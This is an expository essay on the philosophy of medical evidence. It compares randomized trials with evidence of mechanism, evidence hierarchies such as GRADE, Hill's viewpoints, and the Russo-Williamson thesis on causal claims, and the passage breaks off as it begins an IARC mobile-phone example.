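# Mechanistic and difference-making evidence in medicine, and what the debate implies for opaque AI models

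## Trials, mechanisms and the ranking of medical evidence

Medical researchers support the claim that a treatment works with two kinds of evidence. Difference-making evidence concerns whether the outcome differs with the treatment when other factors stay fixed. Evidence of mechanism concerns how the treatment produces the outcome, including which parts of the body are involved, what they do and how they are organized. Evidence-based medicine (EBM), the movement that has set the standards for weighing medical research since the 1990s, grades studies by their design, with randomized trials near the top and evidence of mechanism at or near the bottom. Some philosophers of science think this ranking is a mistake. The dispute now also matters for AI, because doctors can get useful predictions from opaque models, which turn inputs into outputs in ways their users cannot follow.

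Suppose a company claims that its new drug lowers the death rate among people who have had a heart attack. One team of researchers gives the drug to 5,000 such patients and a dummy pill to another 5,000, and after two years counts 400 deaths on the drug and 500 on the dummy pill. Another team finds in the laboratory that the drug blocks a receptor on platelets, the cell fragments that clump together to start a clot. Most heart attacks begin with a clot, so less clumping ought to mean fewer deaths. The trial team knows that fewer patients died on the drug but can't say why, and its results offer little guidance on the kinds of patients the trial left out. The laboratory team can explain why deaths ought to fall, but it hasn't measured whether they do, and its experiments on platelets can't show whether the drug also causes bleeding in the brain.

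### How a trial isolates a difference

The hundred fewer deaths count in the drug's favor only if the drug accounts for them. If the patients who took it also exercised more, exercise might explain the difference. Exercise would then be a confounder, a factor related to both the supposed cause and the outcome that can create a misleading correlation. Wilde (2023) uses this example in *The EBM+ movement* to explain why matching the groups by hand is not enough. Researchers can balance factors they have thought of, such as exercise, age and smoking, but not the others. In a randomized trial, they assign patients to treatment or comparison by chance. Someone who exercises is then as likely to be in one group as in the other, and so is someone who carries an undiscovered gene. If the trial is large, the groups will probably be alike in both respects.

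*Mechanisms and the Evidence Hierarchy* (Clarke, Gillies and colleagues, 2013) describes the logic of trials in terms of probabilities. Researchers estimate P(B | A, C), the probability of the outcome B given the treatment A and a fixed setting of C, the other known causes of B. If that probability changes with A, the claim that A causes B gains support. However, the change could be due to another cause of B, C′, that nobody measured and that is correlated with A. Random allocation removes any systematic correlation between A and C′, but a chance correlation can remain, and the risk of one approaches zero only as the number of patients grows without limit.

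The philosopher John Worrall objects, as Wilde relates, that a high chance of balance on each factor does not mean a high chance of balance on all of them. If each of 100 independent factors has a 5% chance of being unbalanced, the chance that at least one is unbalanced is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or over 99%. But this proves less than it seems to, because only the net effect of all the imbalances on the outcome threatens a trial, and the result's margin of error already allows for that. Wilde, too, grants that the mere theoretical chance of a confounder may not stop trials from establishing a result in practice.

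Random allocation does not prevent biases that arise after patients are assigned to a treatment. Patients who know they are getting the new drug may feel better because they know, and doctors who know may watch them more closely or judge doubtful symptoms more favourably. Blinding means keeping this knowledge from the patients, from the people who treat and assess them, or (in a double-blind trial) from both, usually with a placebo, a dummy treatment that looks like the real one. Biased judgment is a much greater concern when the outcome is pain than when it is death.

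A single trial is often too small to settle much, so researchers also use meta-analysis, which merges the results of several trials into one estimate and normally gives more weight to the more precise ones. A systematic review finds the studies by searching according to explicit rules. *Evidence-Based Medicine* (Evidence-Based Medicine Working Group, 1992), the paper that launched the movement, showed how a doctor can use the result. A patient, Mr Jones, has had a heart attack, and his risk of a major vascular event in the first year is 4%. A meta-analysis of aspirin trials suggests that aspirin cuts such a risk by a quarter, which would lower his to 3%, so doctors would have to treat 100 patients like him to prevent one event. Low-dose aspirin is cheap and does little harm, so Mr Jones should take it. The argument makes no use of aspirin's effect on platelets.

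### What a mechanism is, and what counts as evidence of one

Clarke and colleagues use a definition by the philosophers Phyllis Illari and Jon Williamson, in which a mechanism for a phenomenon consists of entities and activities organized so that they are responsible for it. When the heart pumps blood, the entities are muscular chambers, valves, and a patch of cells that fires at regular intervals. The activities are contracting, opening, shutting and passing on the electrical signal. The organization matters as much as the parts, since a heart with its valves facing the wrong way would not send blood round the body. *Evaluating Evidence of Mechanisms in Medicine* (Parkkinen, Wallmann and Wilde, 2018) also counts as a mechanism a process that runs along a path, such as a molecule's journey through the bloodstream from injection to breakdown.

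Evidence of such things can come from many sources. Parkkinen and colleagues list test-tube experiments, medical imaging, autopsies, animal experiments, simulations, well-confirmed theory and clinical trials. Treating "evidence of mechanism" as a synonym for "laboratory evidence" is an easy mistake that causes a lot of confusion. If the researchers in the heart trial also measure how much their patients' platelets clump, they are testing a link of the proposed mechanism in the patients themselves. Even a trial that counts only deaths gives indirect evidence that *some* mechanism exists, though it doesn't show what the mechanism is. Once chance, bias and confounding have become implausible explanations, the remaining explanation is that the drug somehow causes the difference. Clarke and colleagues accept that a trial could in principle establish a causal claim by itself in this way, though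 they think few real trials are large enough and good enough.

Mechanistic reasoning is an inference from what researchers know of mechanisms to whether a treatment will have a given effect on patients. Wilde's example is glue ear, a build-up of sticky fluid in the middle ear. A surgeon puts a grommet, a small valve, into the eardrum to equalize the pressure and let the fluid drain, so the patient should get better. Even if the evidence about pressure is excellent, the inference can be bad, because some other process in the ear can undo the gain. According to Wilde, the current view is that grommets bring no benefit for glue ear, and the philosopher Jeremy Howick has compiled a list of similar failures. Such failures give reason to doubt the inference, but they don't show that the observations of pressure and drainage were poor or that those observations have no use alongside a trial.

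### The revolt against expert opinion

The Working Group recalled that the randomized trial was an oddity in 1960. Doctors who wanted to know whether a treatment worked drew on their own experience, a textbook, a local expert, or pathophysiology, the science of how disease disturbs the body's functions. The Scottish doctor Archie Cochrane attacked these habits in *Effectiveness and Efficiency* (1972). In *The Pyramid Schema*, Blunt (2026) reads Cochrane as arguing there that only randomized trials offer high-quality evidence.

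Twenty years later the Working Group, based at McMaster University in Canada, turned the complaint into a program for training doctors. Its paper opens with a man of 43 who has just had his first seizure. In the old style, the junior doctor asks a senior one, who says that the risk of another seizure is high but can't give a number, and the patient goes home vaguely frightened. In the new style, the junior doctor searches a database, which costs $2.68 and takes half an hour, including the walk to the library. She finds a sound study and tells the patient that his risk is between 43% and 51% within one year and between 51% and 60% within three, and that it will probably drop below 20% if he goes 18 months without a seizure.

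The Working Group criticised reliance on authority as much as reliance on physiology. It listed, among the assumptions of the old style of medicine, the belief that understanding the mechanisms of disease is a sufficient guide to practice. It called mechanisms "necessary but insufficient guides" because a rationale based on them may be wrong. But it also held that doctors need pathophysiology to judge whether a trial's result applies to their patients, most of whom would have been excluded from the trial because they were too old, too sick or had another illness. This use of pathophysiology is hard to find in the rankings that later came to stand for EBM.

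The distrust of mechanistic evidence had a basis in experience. In *The state of mechanistic research in the evidence-based medicine era*, Berg, Durrer and colleagues (2025) defend experimental physiology but concede that mechanistic theories repeatedly failed to predict how treatments would affect patients and sometimes led to harmful practice. Several mechanisms operate at once in a living body, and one can cancel another. Berg and colleagues add that the low rank of mechanistic studies reflects how little they can directly inform clinical decisions, not their scientific value.

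### From the Canadian Task Force to GRADE

An evidence hierarchy ranks studies by method. Blunt has identified 195 such hierarchies and considers the first that a follower of EBM would recognize to be the Canadian Task Force on the Periodic Health Examination's 1979 proposal. Observational studies, in which researchers don't assign the treatment, are in the middle of nearly every hierarchy. They include cohort studies, which follow a group of people over time, and case-control studies, which compare people who have a disease with people who don't.

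Oxford's Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine published its first levels of evidence in 1998 and revised them in 2011. In 2006, the UK's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) used separate lists for treatments and diagnostic tests. By 2009 it was advocating GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), now the most widely adopted system.

| Scheme | Top | Bottom | Place of mechanisms |
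|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian Task Force, 1979 | Randomized trials | Opinion, clinical experience, descriptive studies, expert committees | No level of their own |
| NICE, treatments, 2006 | High-quality meta-analyses, systematic reviews and randomized trials | Expert opinion, formal consensus | No level of their own |
| NICE, diagnostic tests, 2006 | Systematic reviews of the best test comparisons | Consensus, expert reports, unappraised experience, physiology, bench research | Lowest level |
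| Oxford, treatment benefits, 2011 | Systematic reviews of randomized trials | "Mechanism-based reasoning" | Lowest level |
| GRADE, as NICE gave it in 2009 | Randomized trials, which start at "high" | Anything that is neither a trial nor an observational study | "Very low" |

The Oxford wording refers to the kind of inference that failed with the grommets, but Clarke and colleagues take it to cover roughly everything they call evidence of mechanism. If their reading is right, a careful autopsy study ranks the same as a surgeon's hunch about drainage.

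GRADE is more flexible than a plain list. Assessors give a body of evidence a starting level, then lower it for risk of bias, unexplained inconsistency, imprecision, likely publication bias or indirectness, and raise observational evidence for a large effect or a dose-response relationship (Shimonovich, Pearce and colleagues, *Assessing causality in epidemiology*, 2020). Mechanisms come in mostly through indirectness, the gap between what researchers studied and what the decision is about. According to *An abductive inferential system approach to weight of evidence syntheses* (2026), recent GRADE work gives more guidance on when this gap matters, but still treats a mechanism as a surrogate, a measurement that substitutes for the outcome of interest. The German Nutrition Society's guideline protocol, *Dietary carbohydrate intake and health-related outcomes* (2025), tells assessors to take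 off one level when an effect is biologically implausible, so the lack of a believable mechanism can lower the grade.

The older lists are still in use. The *IUGA International Guidelines on Obstetric Anal Sphincter Injuries* (2026) grade evidence on the same eight steps as the NICE treatment list of 2006, with no step for mechanisms. *Artificial Intelligence in Plastic Surgery* (2026) grades a hundred papers on the American Society of Plastic Surgeons' scale, which puts physiology and bench research at the bottom with expert opinion. Clarke and colleagues name the International Agency for Research on Cancer as one of the few bodies that try to consider mechanisms systematically.

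Many people know the hierarchy as a pyramid. Blunt traced the first one to Martin Mellish, a course writer who drew it in twenty minutes in the winter of 1996–97 for medical students in Brooklyn. Mellish put laboratory and animal studies at the base because the better studies could not exist without them. Later authors copied the shape but not this reasoning, and one explained in 2005 that the risk of bias increases toward the base.

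### Hill's nine viewpoints

Before the hierarchies, the usual guide to causal claims in medicine was a 1965 lecture on occupational disease. The English statistician Austin Bradford Hill (1965), in *The Environment and Disease*, asked when an observed association justifies a verdict of causation, in a field where nobody could decently assign people to breathe dust. He offered nine viewpoints. Clarke and colleagues have since sorted them by what they indicate:

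| Viewpoint | Question | Bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Strength | How large is the association? | Difference-making |
| Consistency | Do different people find it in different places and by different methods? | Difference-making |
| Specificity | Does it hold only for particular workers and diseases? | Difference-making |
| Temporality | Did the supposed cause come first? | Mechanism |
| Biological gradient | Does more exposure go with more disease? | Both |
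| Plausibility | Does it make biological sense? | Mechanism |
| Coherence | Does it square with the known facts of the disease? | Mechanism |
| Experiment | Does the disease decline when someone removes the exposure? | Both |
| Analogy | Has something similar had a similar effect? | Mechanism |

The sorting is rough. Temporality could equally go in the other group, since a change that comes after the outcome can't have made a difference to it. A gradient is weaker evidence than it looks because confounding can easily produce one, as Shimonovich and colleagues point out. In their example, overcrowding causes both drinking and tuberculosis, so heavier drinkers could have more tuberculosis even if alcohol had no effect on the disease.

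According to Clarke and colleagues, Hill's nine viewpoints balance correlation with mechanism, and the evidence hierarchies have lost that balance. Hill, however, said that biological plausibility is helpful but is a feature "we cannot demand", because it depends on the biological knowledge of the day. He recalled a nineteenth-century essayist who thought it absurd to blame typhus on the vermin of an emigrant ship, though lice do carry typhus. He also described about a thousand workers and pensioners of a nickel refinery in South Wales. Between 1929 and 1938, sixteen of them died of lung cancer, compared with one death expected from national rates, and eleven died of cancer of the nasal sinuses, compared with a fraction of one. Deaths from causes other than cancer were about as common as expected. Nobody had identified the agent, and no animal experiment had supported the link until shortly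 before Hill wrote. Hill still doubted that anyone would hesitate to call this proof of a grave industrial hazard.

But Hill also let knowledge of a mechanism make him more cautious about a trial result. He had designed the pioneering randomized trial of streptomycin against tuberculosis, which had a favorable result. The *Protocol* (2025) for a review of face masks recounts that he did not regard the drug's effectiveness as settled, because bacteria can become resistant to it.

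Everyone in the dispute would keep trials and agrees that physiology helps people invent drugs worth testing. They disagree about what it takes to establish that a treatment works. One view is that difference-making evidence can suffice if it is good enough, as it did for Hill at the nickel refinery. The philosophers Federica Russo and Jon Williamson argued in 2007 that researchers normally also have to establish that some mechanism links the treatment to the outcome and can account for the difference it makes.

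## Two accounts of what a cause is: making a difference and producing an effect

Russo and Williamson's demand for both a correlation and a mechanism raises an older question about what doctors mean when they say a drug caused a recovery. They may mean that the recovery depended on the drug, so the patient would have stayed ill without it. Or they may mean that the drug produced the recovery through a series of events that ran from the pill to the healed tissue. Usually both are true, but philosophers have closely studied the cases where only one is, to test whether "cause" has one meaning or two.

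### Causes as difference-makers

On the simplest counterfactual account, one event caused another if both happened and the second would not have happened without the first. Collins, Hall and Paul call this approach the clear favorite among philosophers who want to explain causal facts by what happens and by the laws of nature (*Counterfactuals and Causation*). Hernán and Robins illustrate the idea with a patient named Zeus, who receives a new heart on January 1 and dies five days later (*Causal Inference*, 2020). If he would have been alive on the fifth day without the transplant, the transplant killed him. Hera also receives a new heart and is alive five days later, but she would have been alive without it, so the transplant had no effect on her five-day survival.

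Low air pressure causes both falling barometers and storms. It is therefore natural to think that if the barometer had not fallen, there would have been no storm, even though the barometer doesn't cause the storm. Interventionists, of whom the philosopher James Woodward is the best known, deal with this by specifying how the change has to come about. For them, X causes Y if an intervention on X would change Y. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* lists four conditions on an intervention. It must set X by itself, overriding whatever normally sets X; it must not affect Y by a route that bypasses X; it must not result from anything that affects Y by such a route; and it must leave the other causes of Y as they were. Pushing the barometer's needle down by hand meets all four conditions and doesn't produce a storm.

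A randomized trial is designed to meet the same conditions with patients. A coin toss replaces whatever else would decide who gets the drug, and does not itself affect recovery. The placebo controls for the bypass, which here is the benefit of simply taking a pill.

Critics object that Woodward's definition is circular, since to intervene on something is to cause it to change. Woodward accepts that the definition doesn't explain causation in noncausal terms. But it is still informative, because a researcher can check how the coin toss assigned the treatment without already knowing whether the treatment works.

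### The average treatment effect

Statisticians put the same idea into numbers. Each patient has two potential outcomes, Y(1) with the treatment and Y(0) without it or with the alternative. The effect on that patient is Y(1) − Y(0). *Need for individual causal effects* gives invented figures for how many years each of eight patients would live after a new operation and after the standard one.

| Patient | New surgery, Y(1) | Standard surgery, Y(0) | Effect |
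|---|---|---|---|
| John | 14 | 13 | +1 |
| Caren | 0 | 6 | −6 |
| Joyce | 1 | 4 | −3 |
| Robert | 2 | 5 | −3 |
| Ruth | 3 | 6 | −3 |
| Nick | 1 | 6 | −5 |
| Peter | 10 | 8 | +2 |
| Torey | 9 | 8 | +1 |
| Average | 5 | 7 | −2 |

The average treatment effect is E[Y(1) − Y(0)], where E stands for the average over the population. Here it is −2, so the new surgery shortens these patients' lives by two years on average.

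No hospital could compile this table, because a surgeon operates on John one way or the other and sees only one of his two numbers. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, called this the fundamental problem of causal inference. He got around it by using the fact that the average of the differences equals the difference of the averages, E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)]. Researchers can estimate those two averages from different people.

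It matters a great deal which people get the new operation. Suppose the surgeons know their patients so well that they give it only to John, Peter and Torey, the three who gain from it. Those three live 11 years on average, and the other five, with the standard operation, live 5.4. Comparing the averages suggests that the new surgery adds 5.6 years. But the three would have averaged 9.7 years with the standard operation, so the new one gave them only 1.3 extra years on average.

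Now suppose the surgeons draw lots, and four of the eight get the new operation. There are 70 ways to pick four people out of eight, and each patient is in the new-surgery group in exactly half of them. Averaged over all 70 draws, the new-surgery group lives 5 years and the other group 7, and the difference is −2, the true effect. If A = 1 marks the patients who get the new surgery, the reasoning is:

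E[Y | A = 1] = E[Y(1) | A = 1] = E[Y(1)]

The first step holds because a patient who has the new surgery lives as long as she would live with the new surgery. The second holds because the group was chosen at random, so who gets the surgery doesn't depend on how well they would do after it. The surgeons in the earlier example made the second step fail.

A single random assignment can still give a badly wrong estimate. If John, Joyce, Ruth and Peter get the new surgery, they live 7 years on average against 6.25 for the rest, and the harmful surgery looks slightly helpful. If Caren, Robert, Ruth and Torey get it, the surgery seems to shorten life by more than four years. Estimates vary less from one assignment to another in larger trials.

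No trial of this kind, however large, can fill in the last column. The averages of 5 and 7 could also arise if every patient lost exactly two years, instead of Peter gaining two and Caren losing six as in the table. The statistician Jerzy Neyman defined individual effects in 1923 and, according to *Problem of causal inference*, already knew that they could vary and that estimating them takes assumptions beyond the data. People make such assumptions routinely. Someone who flicks a light switch assumes the room would otherwise have stayed dark, because it was dark a moment ago and nothing else has changed. Holland calls this the scientific solution, but it is hard to apply to an operation that nobody can undo.

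### Causes as producers

In the process theories of the philosophers Wesley Salmon and Phil Dowe, a continuous process must connect a cause to its effect and carry something between them. In Salmon's early version, the process carries a mark, as a beam of white light stays red after passing through a red filter. In later versions, it carries energy, momentum or another conserved quantity. An X-ray breaking a strand of DNA is a clear medical example, since the radiation transfers energy to the molecule.

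Few explanations in medicine go down to that level. In mechanist accounts, the connection can be a mechanism made of larger parts, such as cells and organs. An older definition by Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver is close to Illari and Williamson's, but requires the entities and activities to be "productive of regular changes". Stuart Glennan defines a mechanism as a complex system that produces a behavior through the interaction of its parts, where general rules describe how a change in one part goes with a change in another.

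Fiorentino and Dammann, in *Evidence, Illness, and Causation*, point out that "productive" here seems to be another word for "causing", in which case a mechanism can't explain what causation is. A mechanist could reply that particular activities such as binding, cutting and pumping are the basic notions, and that "producing" is only a general word for them. That may be right, but then mechanists, like interventionists, explain causation using other causal ideas.

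### Hall's argument that there are two concepts

In *Two Concepts of Causation* (2004), the philosopher Ned Hall argued that people use the word "cause" for two different relations, dependence and production. In his example, Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it, and Billy's flies through the spot where the bottle had been. Suzy's throw, not Billy's, plainly broke the bottle, but the shattering did not depend on her throw because the bottle would have shattered without it. To rule out even a slight difference in when or how the bottle would have broken, Hall borrows an idea from Stephen Yablo and gives Billy a computerized rock that, without Suzy's throw, would have broken the bottle at exactly the same moment and in exactly the same way.

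Philosophers who want to base causation on dependence can account for the case by adding three principles. Transitivity means that a cause of a cause is also a cause of the final effect. Locality means that an unbroken series of events in space and time connects each cause to its effect. Intrinsicness means that whether a process is causal depends only on the process and the laws of nature, not on what else is nearby. Billy's presence nearby therefore doesn't affect whether Suzy caused the bottle to break.

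Hall's other main example uses these principles to argue against dependence. Suzy is now flying a bomber. Hundreds of miles away, her escort Billy shoots down a fighter pilot called Enemy, who would otherwise have shot her down. The bombing depends on Billy's shot, because without it Suzy would not have reached the target. Hall calls this double prevention, because Billy prevents something that would have prevented the bombing.

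If Billy's shot is a cause of the bombing, locality fails, because no series of events leads from the dogfight to the bomber. Intrinsicness fails too. Suppose Enemy's base had been about to order him home. Billy fires the same shots and Suzy drops the same bombs, but the bombing no longer depends on Billy, and the only change is in what some officers at a distant base intended. Transitivity also fails. Enemy's alarm clock woke him that morning, so he was there for Billy to shoot, and the shot saved the mission. By transitivity, the alarm clock helped cause the bombing, which is absurd.

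Hall keeps all the principles but divides them between two concepts of causation. Transitivity, locality and intrinsicness are true of production. Dependence has its own rules, which allow omissions (things that fail to happen) to be causes. He admits that he has no positive argument for drawing the line exactly here. To the objection that needing two concepts is a serious drawback, he replies with an analogy. Someone who has lost their keys in a room should search the well-lit part first, but the good light is no reason to believe the keys are there. Similarly, it makes sense to look for a single concept first, but that is no reason to believe that a single concept is enough.

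### Where the accounts part in medicine

Suppose two nurses independently each inject a fatal dose of potassium into the same patient at the same moment. His death does not depend on either injection alone, since the other would have killed him. But potassium from both syringes reaches his heart, so both injections are causes on the production view. If researchers randomized one injection among patients who were all getting the other, they would find that it had no average effect on deaths, even though the dose is lethal. A defender of the dependence view can correctly reply that each injection would have made a difference without the other, but she then needs a rule for deciding which facts to suppose were different.

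Omitted treatment, by contrast, is a problem for production theories. Suppose a patient does not take her medicine and her heart stops. Most people would say that missing the medicine caused her death, but nothing travels from an untaken pill to a heart, so on Salmon and Dowe's theories only the disease is a cause. This seems a poor result for medicine, where failure to treat is a standard explanation of death. Dependence theories, however, count too many things as causes. The patient would also have lived if a passing stranger had made her take the pill, yet few people would list the stranger among the causes. Hall remarks that his typing depends on a meteorite not hitting his house. People narrow the list by asking who ought to have done something, and they can't learn that from physiology.

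Some cancer drugs work by double prevention. T cells, which kill cancerous cells, carry a receptor called PD-1 that inhibits them when activated, and many tumors carry a molecule that activates it. Nivolumab is an antibody that blocks the receptor, so the tumor can no longer stop the attack. The tumor shrinks because of the drug, in the sense that the shrinking depends on it, but the drug transfers nothing to the tumor, and the T cells kill it. Hall's point about the distant base also applies here. If the tumor had no way to activate PD-1, the antibody could still bind to the T cells while they killed the tumor, but the drug would have made no difference.

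Pharmacologists would still call this the drug's mechanism of action. Machamer, Darden and Craver can agree, because they count inhibiting as an activity, but Salmon and Dowe can't. So "evidence of mechanism", in the sense that matters in medicine, is not the same as evidence of production in the strict sense, because much of it concerns things that block other things.

*Two Concepts of Double Prevention* (Skow, 2023) offers a compromise in which someone who interrupts a prevention already under way is a cause of what follows, but someone who blocks it before it starts is not. An antibody that frees T cells from a brake already in action would then help cause the tumor to shrink, while the same antibody given before the brake acts would not. This distinction may well match how people use the word "cause", but it gives an oncologist no reason to treat patients in the two cases differently.

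The last case is a treatment whose benefits and harms cancel. Hernán and Robins put Zeus in a family of twenty, and UC Davis' *A Definition of Causal Effect* reproduces their table of what would happen to each member. Six would die within five days only if they had the transplant, and another six only if they did not. Of the remaining eight, four would die and four would live either way. Ten would therefore die if everyone had a transplant and ten if no one did, so the average effect is zero. A flawless trial in a huge population of such people would find no average effect, even though the transplant would determine whether twelve in every twenty lived or died.

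The conflict here is more between dependence in a person and dependence in a population than between dependence and production. Knowledge of a mechanism could also be most useful here. If the six deaths came from, say, an immune reaction that doctors could test for beforehand, they could compare outcomes separately in people with and without the reaction, and the hidden effects would show up as differences.

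Effects can cancel inside one person, too. Birth control pills can cause blood clots, but they also prevent pregnancy, which can itself cause clots. Whether the pill "causes clots" depends on whether we mean its effect through one route or the combined effect of both.

### One concept, two, or many

*Of Humean Bondage* (Hitchcock 2003) uses the pill as one of its examples and goes further than Hall, concluding that there may be no single causal relation, only many ways in which events are connected. *Metaphysics of Causation* (Kistler 2025) judges that none of the main accounts completely reduces causation to something else, though some of them separate useful notions, such as a total cause and a contributing one. Medicine seems to need at least these distinctions. Once a doctor has said that the pill raises the risk of clots by one route and lowers it by another, asking which is the real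 causal claim adds nothing.

Others have kept looking for a single account. Andreas and Guenther (2022) say their analysis handles overdetermination, preemption (Suzy's rock getting there first) and double prevention. If it holds up, it removes Hall's main reason for splitting the concept. Some philosophers keep only production and deny that dependence is a causal notion, which leaves them with the problem of the untaken pill.

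Another strategy is to argue that production already involves difference-making. Stathis Psillos argues that mechanists need counterfactuals. A mechanist who claims that two parts of a cell interact, rather than merely change one after the other, implies that the second would have behaved differently if the first had. Glennan's rules relating one change to another come close to making this explicit. Hall's own tentative definition of production is similar, since it depends on which sets of events would have been enough for the effect if nothing else had happened. In Michael Strevens's account, there is a single web of physical influence at the most basic level, and facts about difference-making summarize parts of it, much as an object's center of mass summarizes where its matter is.

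Applied to medicine, this leads to the claim that a mechanism must itself make a difference. A receptor belongs to a drug's mechanism only if changing the receptor would change the result, and the differences that a trial finds between groups of patients come from differences of this kind inside their bodies. This claim has much in its favor, since biologists commonly test a proposed mechanism by disabling one part and watching what happens. Much of the evidence of mechanism is therefore difference-making evidence on a small scale. But the problem in the potassium case also arises inside cells. Organisms often have backup pathways, so a biologist who disables a part that was producing the result may see no change because a backup takes over.

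Russo and Williamson (2010), in *Epistemic Causality and Evidence-Based Medicine*, reject both accounts, difference-making theories because of overdetermination and mechanistic ones because of the untaken medicine. In their epistemic theory, a causal claim is a guide to inference. "Smoking causes lung cancer" is shorthand for the many predictions, explanations, diagnoses and decisions that a person may rely on. Mechanisms and differences make the claim true only indirectly, by making those inferences succeed. Causation is still objective in this theory, because some sets of inferences work better than others regardless of anyone's opinion.

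Their main argument is that only this theory fits medical practice. They say that if a cause were just a difference-maker, nobody could explain why doctors with strong evidence of a difference still want a mechanism. Nor could anyone explain why doctors who know the mechanism still want statistics, if a cause were just a mechanism.

### What a cause is and what counts as evidence of one

But this is easy to explain, because evidence can be a different kind of thing from what it is evidence for. The height of a column of mercury is good evidence of temperature, although temperature isn't a length. Someone who believes that causes are difference-makers can still want a mechanism, because trials are sometimes biased or mislead by chance, and a known mechanism makes it more likely that the difference is real. Someone who believes that causes are producers can accept a drug because of a trial,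 since a good enough trial is also indirect evidence that some mechanism is at work. Russo and Williamson write that if a difference-making account were correct, good evidence of difference-making would be enough to establish a cause. That is true when the evidence establishes the difference beyond doubt, but whether a trial can do so without help from physiology depends on how reliable trials are, not on what a cause is.

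The epidemiologists Fiorentino and Dammann argue that a study directly shows an association between an exposure and an outcome. Saying that the exposure "makes a difference" already interprets that association as causal, and they think this interpretation needs further support. They also quote the philosopher Alex Broadbent's remark that "we can know that something exists without knowing what it is". Researchers mostly work on that basis. Hernán and Robins, for example, say they are largely agnostic about the metaphysics of causation, and their textbook presents methods for estimating effects. Even Woodward, in *Methodology, ontology, and interventionism*, defends his account as a contribution to method rather than a theory of what causation ultimately is.

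How people want to use a causal claim matters more. Hall asks the reader to imagine a bad player who cares only that her team wins. The team is certain to win if she sits out and will probably lose if she plays. She could help produce a victory only by playing, yet she should obviously stay on the bench. Similarly, a doctor choosing a treatment wants to know how the patient will fare with and without the drug, and whether the drug works by triggering a process or blocking one doesn't matter to that choice. But a pathologist who has to say which of two injections stopped a heart is asking about production, and she can't answer that from an average over other patients.

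The doctor's question is therefore about dependence, but that doesn't tell her whether to trust a trial result that nobody can explain. Two members of a drug committee could agree on what a cause is and still vote differently on the heart drug, one because the trial was large and well run, the other because nobody had found a mechanism for the drug. To settle their disagreement, they would have to compare how often good trials and physiological reasoning have misled doctors.

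## The thesis that causal claims need both kinds of evidence

The Russo-Williamson thesis seems to support the committee member who votes against the heart drug because nobody has found a mechanism for it, but whether it does depends on how the thesis is worded. In *Interpreting Causality in the Health Sciences*, Russo and Williamson (2007) argued that the health sciences base causal claims on evidence of both physical mechanisms and probabilistic dependence. Philosophers now mostly argue about a stricter formulation. In *Establishing Causal Claims in Medicine*, Williamson (2019) says that establishing a causal claim in medicine normally requires establishing both that the supposed cause and effect are "appropriately correlated" and that "there is some mechanism" by which the cause explains instances of the effect and which can account for the correlation.

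On this wording, the committee member is asking for too much. Researchers have to establish that a mechanism exists but not how it works, just as they have to establish a correlation but not its exact size. This weaker requirement makes the thesis easier to defend against historical counterexamples, but it also raises the suspicion that a good trial already satisfies it.

### What the terms mean

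For Williamson, researchers have established a claim when they can properly use it as evidence for judging other claims. This requires high confidence that the claim is true and that later evidence won't overturn it. An established claim can still be false. It makes sense to say that researchers had established stress as the main cause of stomach ulcers and that further work showed they were wrong. Doctors can also sometimes be right to act before a claim is established, such as when a treatment costs little or leaving a patient untreated is dangerous. The committee could therefore approve the heart drug without going against the thesis, as long as it didn't treat the question as settled.

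"Appropriately correlated" means that the supposed cause A and effect B remain dependent when the potential confounders C stay fixed. In symbols, P(B | A, C) differs from P(B | not-A, C) for at least one setting of C. C includes every variable that might plausibly be a confounder, given what people know at the time, so C can omit a confounder that nobody had reason to suspect. The correlation also has to hold in a whole population, not only in the sample that researchers studied.

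The word "normally" allows for the cases that divide the two accounts of causation. When someone is given two lethal injections at once, each kills without making a difference to whether they die. When someone dies because they didn't take a pill, the omission makes a difference, but no process connects the untaken pill to the stopped heart. Considering what would have happened in other circumstances doesn't always save the rule. In Williamson's example, an unstable atom can decay to its ground state through either of two intermediate states, but never both. Each state leads to the ground state without making it more probable, and nobody can remove one route and then vary the other to see whether it makes a difference. Williamson leaves such cases open because they cause little trouble in practice.

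### From a correlation to a mechanism

The main argument for the thesis starts from the many reasons why A and B might be correlated in a dataset. The list below slightly condenses Williamson's and adds some examples.

| Explanation | Example |
|---|---|
| A causes B | The drug prevents deaths |
| B causes A | Patients who are already recovering find it easier to keep taking the drug |
| Confounding | Patients who take the drug also exercise more |
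| Performance bias | Nurses look after the drug group more closely |
| Detection bias | Doctors measure the outcome differently in the two groups |
| Chance | The sample is too small |
| Fishing | Researchers measure forty outcomes, and one of them differs by luck |
| Time trends | Celiac disease and HIV both became more common, for unrelated reasons |
| Overlapping meaning | "Consumption" and "phthisis" are both names for tuberculosis |
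| Part and whole, logic, mathematics or physical law | The mean and the variance of one distribution often move together |

The argument then goes as follows:

1. An observed correlation has many possible explanations, and in most of them A does not cause B.
2. Some of these explanations, such as chance, mean that there is no genuine correlation in the population. Others, such as an unsuspected confounder, leave a genuine correlation that isn't causal.
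3. So even an established correlation does not establish that A causes B.
4. If A does cause B, some mechanism leads from A to B and accounts for the correlation.
5. So to establish that A causes B, researchers must establish that there is such a mechanism.

The first three steps are sound, and the fourth is plausible outside the exceptional cases. The fifth relies on the unstated principle that people who establish a claim must also establish whatever it implies. That principle is reasonable, but it doesn't determine which they must establish first. Someone who establishes that a letter came by post has also established that somebody carried it, without asking about mail carriers. The third step shows that researchers need more than a correlation. Evidence of mechanism can help by indicating which way the causation runs, which variables could be confounders, and whether staff are likely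 to treat the groups differently. But random assignment also removes some rival explanations, and it doesn't require any evidence about physiology.

Russo and Williamson's other argument starts from how doctors use causal claims. Doctors use them to predict what a treatment will do, which requires causes to make a difference, and to explain disease. Smoking explains a patient's lung cancer only if smoke set off a process in her lungs, so a causal claim must also imply a mechanism. This argument leaves the same gap, because it shows what must be true if smoking caused her cancer, but not what researchers must study before they can say that it did.

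### Mobile phones and brain tumors

Williamson illustrates the thesis with a judgment by the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), the World Health Organization body that classifies exposures by the strength of the evidence that they cause cancer. In May 2011 an IARC working group assessed radio waves, including those from mobile phones. The most informative evidence on glioma, a type of brain tumor, came from two case-control studies. Such studies report an odds ratio, here the odds of phone use among people with the tumor divided by the odds among people without it. A value above 1 means that phone use is more common among people with the tumor.

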